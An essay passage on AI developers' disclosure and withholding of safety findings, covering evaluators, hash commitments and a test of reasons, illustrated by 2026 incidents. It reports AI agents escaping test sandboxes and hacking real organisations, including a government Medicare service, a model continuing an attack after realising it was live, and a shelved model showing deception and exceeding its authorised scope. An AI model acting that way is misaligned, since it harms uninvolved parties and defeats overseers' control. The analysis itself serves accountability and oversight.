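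In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information, and none had the right to approve the report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR calls this arrangement a meaningful improvement over earlier ones, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

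In return, METR let any company leave silently at any time before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies took part, but not whether a fifth joined and left. Companies have most reason to leave when a review is going badly, so those that stay may make the industry look safer than it is. If a company did leave, both it and METR would be silently withholding that fact.

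METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Materiality, one criterion for judging a redaction, therefore became the test for whether readers are told about it. A reader who disagrees with METR about what is relevant can't tell how much was redacted.

METR also admits that it needs good relationships with the companies, and that this affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader commented on the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Disclosing these pressures doesn't remove them, but it lets readers discount METR's approval by roughly the right amount.

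### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company for a time, with access similar to an employee's. They can see test results and internal arguments before anyone decides what goes into a report, so they may notice what the report leaves out.

METR tried a version of this at Anthropic in early 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that the monitoring has gaps, but describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. rud.is calls this reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency. Anthropic's reason is much more specific than "public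 safety", and someone who has attacked the system is well placed to judge whether it is true.

In its four-company report, METR proposes that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI, with clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. It designed its pilot to assess a company at regular intervals instead of waiting for each new model. This schedule would help with the biology finding, because a reviewer who visits before the release can still influence the release.

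External auditors, such as those Illinois will require from 2028, are a more formal alternative, though the developer hires them. An auditor who visits once a year may find it easier to keep a distance from the staff than an evaluator who has worked beside them for months, but the evaluator is more likely to hear about a test that nobody documented.

Either kind of reviewer would be more reliable if the company and the reviewer agreed on terms before anyone knew the results. The terms could let the company remove dangerous details from the review but not change its verdict, and let the reviewer announce that a review had ended early. Someone other than the company's managers, such as a regulator or the board, could choose the reviewer and set the fee.

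### Reasons for a secret audience

Sometimes only people who already know a secret can safely hear the full reason for keeping it. It is not obvious that giving reasons does any good then. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former adviser to the US State Department, considers this problem for classified national security decisions in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2019).

Deeks starts from the benefits of giving reasons in public. Agencies explain their rules and judges explain their rulings, so the people affected can assess them. According to *Secret Reason-Giving*, this can improve decisions, deter abuses of power and keep officials closer to the law. Deeks argues that reasons given in secret also bring benefits, in a different form, and that the executive should give them routinely when it makes classified decisions. She calls the practice a "modest yet achievable"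 check.

A developer could check that the stated reason for withholding a finding is the real one by requiring managers to write down their full reason for someone who can reject it. "Public safety" may be enough for a footnote, but it shouldn't satisfy a biosecurity specialist who has read the finding and wants to know which detail would help whom. The managers would have to answer, and might discover that only two paragraphs are dangerous.

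The document would also be evidence of motive, which the withheld text can't provide. An outside reviewer could compare the document with the public notice. If the notice cites public safety but the internal document is about the launch date, the reviewer has probably found the real reason.

Managers who expect an outsider to read their reasons will write them carefully, so finding no bad motive in them proves little. The internal audience may also want the model released as much as the managers do. And the public can't see any benefit unless the company says that it follows this procedure and who can reject a reason. So the practice can't replace a public notice, though it can support one.

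### Committing to the text in advance

A company could alter a withheld passage before a reviewer or a court reads it. A cryptographic commitment guards against this by binding the company to the current text without revealing it to anyone.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called its hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to find a second file with the same hash. So a developer can publish the hash of a passage now and the passage itself years later. Anyone can then hash the passage and check that the result matches the published hash.

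In April 2026, Anthropic withheld details of software flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found, because more than 99% of them still had no fix. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) described several without naming the product. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify, and published hashes of the documents describing those flaws and how to exploit them. Readers could see the type of each one, such as an attack on a web browser or a way past a smartphone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software.

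Anthropic has since used the same method on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic (2026), its public ledger held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026, covering flaws that it had reported or planned to report. At first, each entry shows only the hash and a date. Once the software's maintainers have the report, the entry also shows how severe the flaw is. When the period for fixing the flaw ends, Anthropic publishes the project's name and the details. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to download the published file and check it against the hash.

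A matching hash proves that the company had exactly this file by the time outsiders first saw the hash. The date printed beside it is weaker evidence, because Anthropic takes the ledger's dates from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Independent proof of the date requires a copy of the page from that day.

Before the company opens the file, the hash proves almost nothing about its contents. Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that the files "could be empty". After the company opens it, a matching hash shows that the text is unchanged, but not that it is true or that the stated reason for withholding it was good.

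A hash also doesn't force the company to open the file. In the April scheme, the 135 days start when Anthropic reports a flaw, so a flaw it reports late can stay sealed for much longer. A company could also hash two conflicting accounts of a test and later open whichever suited it. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder, because the company keeps every hash and marks the entries it withdraws. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, readers see only the hash and the date. Most withdrawals probably have innocent causes, such as a duplicate or an edit that required a new hash. For safety findings, though, an outside reviewer should read the withdrawn files.

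The number of hashes can also mislead. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

Short or predictable texts need an extra precaution. Suppose the withheld sentence is "the model gave [no/some/real] help with [pathogen]" and an attacker can list 200 likely pathogens. A laptop could hash all 600 possible sentences in less than a second and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until it discloses the file. Anthropic's files on software flaws contain detailed technical descriptions, which are much harder to guess word for word.

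Since the method behind the biology finding may never be safe to publish, a developer could hash the general result, the task and the method as separate files. It could publish the first file once the general result is no longer sensitive and keep withholding the other two. Meanwhile, a reviewer could read all three, confirm that they match the published hashes, and say whether the stated reason fits each one. State laws require the developer to keep an unredacted copy, and a hash would also let a court check that this copy is the original.

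The developer should also hash its whole internal assessment, not just the redacted passages. Suppose it releases the model with a summary that never mentions the biology test. If it published a hash of the full assessment the same day, the hash would later prove that the company already had the result. It could publish a hash with every release, so that the presence of one would not hint at what the assessment contained. A manager who wanted to hide the finding could still leave it out of the assessment before it was hashed, and then only an employee or an embedded evaluator who knew about the test could tell that it was missing.

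## Which reasons for withholding the test rules out

A reviewer can establish that a company's stated reason is its real one, but a real reason can still be a bad one. To judge a reason, the company can write it as the sentence it would have to publish beside the gap in its report, and ask three questions:

1. Would publishing the sentence defeat its purpose?
2. If so, would the people who defeat it be justified, as Luban's repair of Kant's test asks?
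3. Could the people who bear the risk reasonably object?

A reason fails if the answer is yes to both questions 1 and 2, or to question 3. The idea of a reasonable objection comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Roughly, people can reasonably object to a rule that makes them lose something important if another rule would spare them that loss without burdening anyone else as heavily.

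| Reason | Sentence to publish | Self-defeating? | Justified reaction? | Reasonable objection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | "We left out details that would help someone cause mass harm." | No | Does not arise | No, if it covers only those details |
| Unfixed security hole | "We left out one flaw, which we will fix by 1 March." | No | Does not arise | Only if the date slips or the owner doesn't know |
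| Commercial value | "We left out a method that rivals would copy." | No | Does not arise | Only if people need it to judge a danger |
| Unconfirmed result | "We are repeating one test before we publish it." | No | Does not arise | Only if the wait is long or people are already exposed |
| No harm done | "We do not announce break-ins that harmed nobody." | No | Does not arise | Yes, if the break-in points to a serious risk |
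| Alarm | "We hold back frightening findings to keep you calm." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulation, lawsuits, lost investment | "We left this out because you might regulate us, sue us or sell your shares." | Yes | Nearly always | Yes |

### Details that would help attackers

A rule of withholding details that would help attackers, and announcing that they are being withheld, passes this test for the same reasons it passed Kant's.

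OpenAI gave this kind of reason in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of convincing text. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full version because people could use it to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months. It then released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

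Because OpenAI had announced what it was withholding and why, other researchers could dispute its decision. Some thought it was exaggerating the danger to get attention. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published a replication of the full-size model. After that, OpenAI's secrecy gave much less protection. A company that withholds something to stop attackers should therefore check from time to time whether attackers can get it elsewhere.

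### A hole that nobody has fixed

A company may find a flaw in its own defences, such as a way to steal one of its models. Thieves learn little from a notice that the company is withholding details of one unfixed flaw, as with Project Zero's early announcements. The reason for withholding them lasts only until the company could have finished the repair, so the notice needs to include a date.

A company has no good reason to hide a flaw in somebody else's system from the system's owner, who needs to fix it. In 2026, OpenAI did not promptly tell the Australian government about such a flaw. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI was training and testing an internal model and had asked it to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble finding the figures,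 it broke into a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, mostly from emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for public tip-offs. Staff there read the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

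For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew about a hole in a government server that the agency did not know about. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

### Results that need checking

A developer can say openly that it is repeating a test before publishing the result. A false alarm does harm, and if the model is not yet on sale or in use, people outside the company lose little by waiting a few weeks. Once people are exposed to the danger, the developer should tell them what it knows and say that it is provisional.

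Kwon gave this kind of reason for the Medicare delay when he told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the people affected. He also said, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, that staff had seen the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. That explains why they wrote to a security inbox instead of a minister, but it doesn't explain why they took four weeks.

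OpenAI's first notice was inaccurate despite the wait. In its email of 10 September, the company told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In its later public statement, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A provisional warning in August could hardly have been less accurate on this point and would have let the agency start its own investigation.

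OpenAI has since changed its rule. Kwon told the inquiry that the company would now notify affected people even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had alerted the New South Wales government to a more recent hack within 48 hours.

### Commercial value

If a company says it has left out a training method because rivals would copy it, rivals learn that the method exists but not how it works. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it was leaving out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power it had used, how it had built the training data, and the training method, because of competition and the safety implications of such models.

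Readers couldn't tell which reason applied to which item, as with a single paragraph that covers many redactions. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason. The model's size would have interested rivals, but it is hard to see how it would have helped a criminal. A company should not mention safety where the real reason is competition.

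People can't reasonably object when a company keeps secret a formula they don't need, but they can object when it withholds information they need to judge a danger. GPT-4's training data is a borderline case. Rivals could have learned from it, but outside researchers also needed it to check whether the model had already seen the questions on the tests it passed.

Companies also use the phrase "commercially sensitive" for information that would make customers leave. Preventing rivals from copying something is an acceptable reason to withhold it, but keeping customers from leaving is not, because customers who were told that reason would justifiably stop buying. If a developer withholds the general result of the biology test on commercial grounds, its real reason is probably to keep customers, because a rival can't copy anything from the bare fact that a model gives dangerous help.

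### Incidents that harmed nobody

In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies during a security test. Irregular, the firm that ran the test, had accidentally left the model connected to the internet, and the test's invented target shared its name with a real company. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that the model guessed passwords in one case and used login details from public repositories in the other two. Irregular told Google at the end of July, but Google told the public nothing until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the breaches in September. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had informed the three companies and the federal authorities.

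Google's explanation was that the hacks had caused no harm. It compared them to a bug bounty programme, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding and reporting flaws. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* also reports that Google did not regard the incidents as misalignment, because the model stopped each time it identified the systems as real.

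Google could publish the rule "we do not announce break-ins that harmed nobody" without defeating its purpose. Some threshold for announcements makes sense, because a company that announced every trivial fault would make the serious ones hard to notice. But a harmless break-in can be evidence that a harmful one is possible, just as a near miss between two aircraft is evidence about air safety. The bug bounty comparison is also weak, because companies that run those programmes invite people to look for flaws, and these three companies had not invited Gemini to do so.

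Google's silence may also have misled people into thinking it controlled its models better than its rivals did. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, described Google as one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse.

OpenAI stayed silent for longer about a theft in early 2023, when a hacker got into its internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. Executives told the staff and the board that April. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to the *New York Times*, which broke the story in July 2024. They did not tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

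OpenAI's reason for not announcing the breach concerns only harm to its customers and partners. The public also has an interest in how well the company protects technology that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI could have announced the breach and added that the hacker had not reached the systems where the company builds its models.

### Keeping the public calm

The managers who know about the biology finding may sincerely want to avoid frightening people, and fear can do harm. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because many people drove instead of flying. Similarly, a frightening report about a model might put patients off a useful medical tool built on it.

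The managers would have to publish the sentence "We hold back frightening findings to keep you calm." Readers would then know that the company may have frightening findings it won't mention. They could no longer take comfort from a reassuring report, because the company would publish the same report whatever it had found.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 models produce a frightening finding. If the company publishes every finding, readers can worry about those 10 models and relax about the other 90. If it hides the frightening findings and readers know this, a sensible reader gives each model a 10% chance of having a hidden problem. If worry is proportional to the chance of a problem, total worry is the same in both cases, since 100 models at 10% add up to the same as 10 models at 100%. Hiding the findings only moves worry from the dangerous models to the safe ones.

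The managers could reply that real people overreact to vivid news. Suppose a published finding makes readers worry three times as much as they should. People's total worry would then be right for 30 dangerous models if the company publishes, but only for 10 if it openly follows the rule of hiding such findings. So the published rule could leave people calmer overall. But people exposed to the 10 dangerous models would worry a tenth as much as they should, while everyone else would worry for no reason. A company that expects an overreaction would do better to publish the finding and explain clearly how large the danger is. People will believe that explanation only if they trust the company to tell them bad news.

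Readers who stop trusting the company's reports would be justified, because they read them to learn about findings like these. The people who would defeat this purpose are the ones the company says it is protecting, unlike the gangsters who would hide from a police raid. So this reason fails the test even with Luban's repair.

The people at risk can also object that being alarmed can be useful. After learning of the biology finding, a hospital might check its supplies, a business might stop using the model, and a voter might write to a legislator. The managers may think it cruel to worry people who can't protect themselves, but they can't know who those people are, and even someone who can't avoid a danger can complain about it.

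Managers may also overestimate how badly people will react. Enrico Quarantelli and other disaster sociologists have found that people rarely panic in fires and earthquakes and usually try to help one another. This is only indirect evidence about how people react to news of a laboratory test, and the public is already uneasy about AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) cites a survey from August 2026, before the Medicare breach became public, in which 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity.

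British ministers tried to keep the public calm about BSE, or mad cow disease, in the years before 1996. The official inquiry, led by Lord Phillips, reported in 2000 that the government had not lied, but had believed the risk to humans was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction. In March 1996 the government had to announce that the disease had probably spread to people. The inquiry concluded that the campaign of reassurance had been a mistake, that the public felt betrayed, and that the government had also lost credibility on other risks. We should be careful about generalising from this case, because nobody holds an inquiry into a reassurance that turns out to be right. But it shows that people managing a risk can mislead the public badly even if they have good motives and believe what they are saying.

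Alarm is a much better reason for secrecy if the fear itself would cause the damage, as in a bank run. A bank that could have survived will fail if enough depositors expect it to fail and withdraw their money. In October 2008 the Bank of England's secret emergency loans to RBS and HBOS reached £61.6 billion. The Bank of England revealed the loans in November 2009, after they had been repaid. A central bank could announce in advance that it may lend secretly in a crisis and will disclose the loans afterwards, and depositors would have good reason to accept that rule. Others could still object, such as the Lloyds shareholders who voted to take over HBOS without knowing about the loans.

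Fear of the biology finding is different, because a model that helps people make weapons is just as dangerous whether or not the public fears it.

### A short delay with a date

A company could adopt a narrower rule: "We may hold back a finding for up to 14 days while we take steps to protect people. We will then publish it with the date on which we found it." Publishing this rule does not defeat its purpose, which is to gain time, not to keep people calm. Readers would know that a reassuring report might omit findings from the previous 14 days, but they could still rely on it for anything older.

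The people at risk could accept this rule if the protective steps work better in secret. For example, a developer may need a week to strengthen its filters before attackers hear that the model is worth trying. The developer should not release the model during the delay, and should restrict it immediately if it is already on sale. It should also immediately tell anyone who could protect themselves or fix the problem. When the delay ends, it should say what steps it took, because a delay without any would rest on the alarm reason, even with a time limit.

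American securities law already allows a similar delay. Since December 2023, listed companies have generally had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They can delay disclosure, at first for up to 30 days, if the US attorney general finds that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. So someone outside the company has to approve the delay, and the worry that disclosure would frighten investors is not a valid reason for it.

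A company can still gain time by delaying its decision on whether an incident is material. For AI findings, the 14 days should therefore start when a tester first records the result, and an outsider should approve any extension.

The incidents of recent years compare with this rule as follows.

| Incident | Company knew | People affected knew | Public knew | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
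| Theft from OpenAI's staff forum | By April 2023 | Staff and board in April 2023 | July 2024, from a newspaper | No customer or partner information taken |
| Gemini's break-ins | End of July 2026 | By September 2026 | September 2026, after a newspaper asked | No harm done |
| OpenAI's break-in at Medicare | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister | Wanted more facts first |
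| Claude's break-ins | 24 July 2026 | 27 July | 30 July, from the company | Published within a week |

Anthropic came closest to following it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own past tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed off. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*, Anthropic began the review on 23 July and suspended all its cybersecurity tests. It found three break-ins the next day, told the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

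Anthropic called the break-ins an operational failure more than a failure of alignment, blaming a misunderstanding with Irregular about whether the test environment had internet access. That explanation suits Anthropic, but readers can question it because the company also disclosed that an older model had continued its attack after seeing signs that it was on the real internet. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the company did not name the organisations. Naming them could have invited further attacks, since Claude had got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

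The Australian government also waited to tell the public about the Medicare breach. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister announced the breach nine days later, Australian time. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The government could justify a short delay to fix the flaw and look for other damage, but not one to prepare its publicity.

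### Regulation, lawsuits and lost investment

A company afraid of regulation would have to publish "We left this out because legislators might restrict us if they knew." Legislators who read this would demand the missing result, and rightly, because deciding what to restrict is their job.

The company may be right that legislators could misunderstand one alarming result and pass a bad law, but it can publish the result with its argument against the law. If it hides the evidence, nobody can tell whether the law would have been a mistake.

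Companies are right that disclosure can lead to regulation. O'Neill and Ghaffary report that the accidental hacks of 2026 were already prompting some politicians to call for federal guardrails or other oversight, and Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Kwon said it would set clear expectations, after OpenAI had tried to work out a standard for its own voluntary disclosures.

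A rare exception is a government that would use the biology finding to make a weapon. Such a government would not be justified in demanding the details, and a developer could openly refuse it for the same reason it refuses any other attacker.

A company also cannot justify hiding what happened by saying that the people it harmed might sue, because they would be entitled to sue. It can still keep its lawyers' advice confidential and decline to discuss who was at fault while a case is pending. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court drew a similar line, holding that legal privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts.

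The sentence for investors would be "We left this out so that you would keep paying more for our shares than you would if you knew." Investors who read it would reasonably sell. Disclosure can be expensive, as OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done.

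Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that OpenAI plans to investigate the cause of the problem. The announcement came just before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI may also have gained a reputation for caution, so we can't tell how much the disclosure hurt it overall. But OpenAI did publish bad news about its own model and say how it was responding.

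A company can also withhold information by controlling what its former staff say. In May 2024, *Vox* reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and not to reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and he had not known about the provision. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

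Stated publicly, the policy behind these agreements would be "We stop former staff from criticising us, and from telling you that we do." OpenAI could not have published this without revealing what the second half was meant to hide. Before the *Vox* story, outsiders might have taken former employees' silence as a sign that they had no serious complaints, but the story gave them good reason not to. OpenAI could have protected its trade secrets with an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which it would not have needed to hide.

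### An openly announced secret can still be wrong

A company can honestly announce that it is keeping a secret, have an acceptable reason, and still be wrong to keep it. Suppose a developer announces that it has withheld the method behind the biology finding because the method would help attackers. Vaccine makers and public health laboratories may need the method to prepare. If the developer doesn't share it with them in confidence, it has made people less safe, even though its notice is accurate and its reason passes the test.

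The notice also doesn't justify anything else the developer does. If the developer sells the model with weak filters, the release endangers people, whatever the developer has said about the missing test.

Openly withholding information can even help the practice spread. Once a leading company has announced an omission without much consequence, its rivals can more easily do the same. Researchers criticised OpenAI for what it left out of its GPT-4 report, but they couldn't make it publish the missing details. Two months later, Google openly withheld the size and architecture of its own new model, PaLM 2.

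An open explanation also doesn't settle who should make the decision. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that no private company should decide whether a potentially dangerous model is safe enough to release. He points out that companies have financial reasons to release the best model on the market, and that OpenAI's competitors may not make the same choice. An honest notice lets the public object, but objectors still need a regulator, a court or a legislature that can overrule the company.
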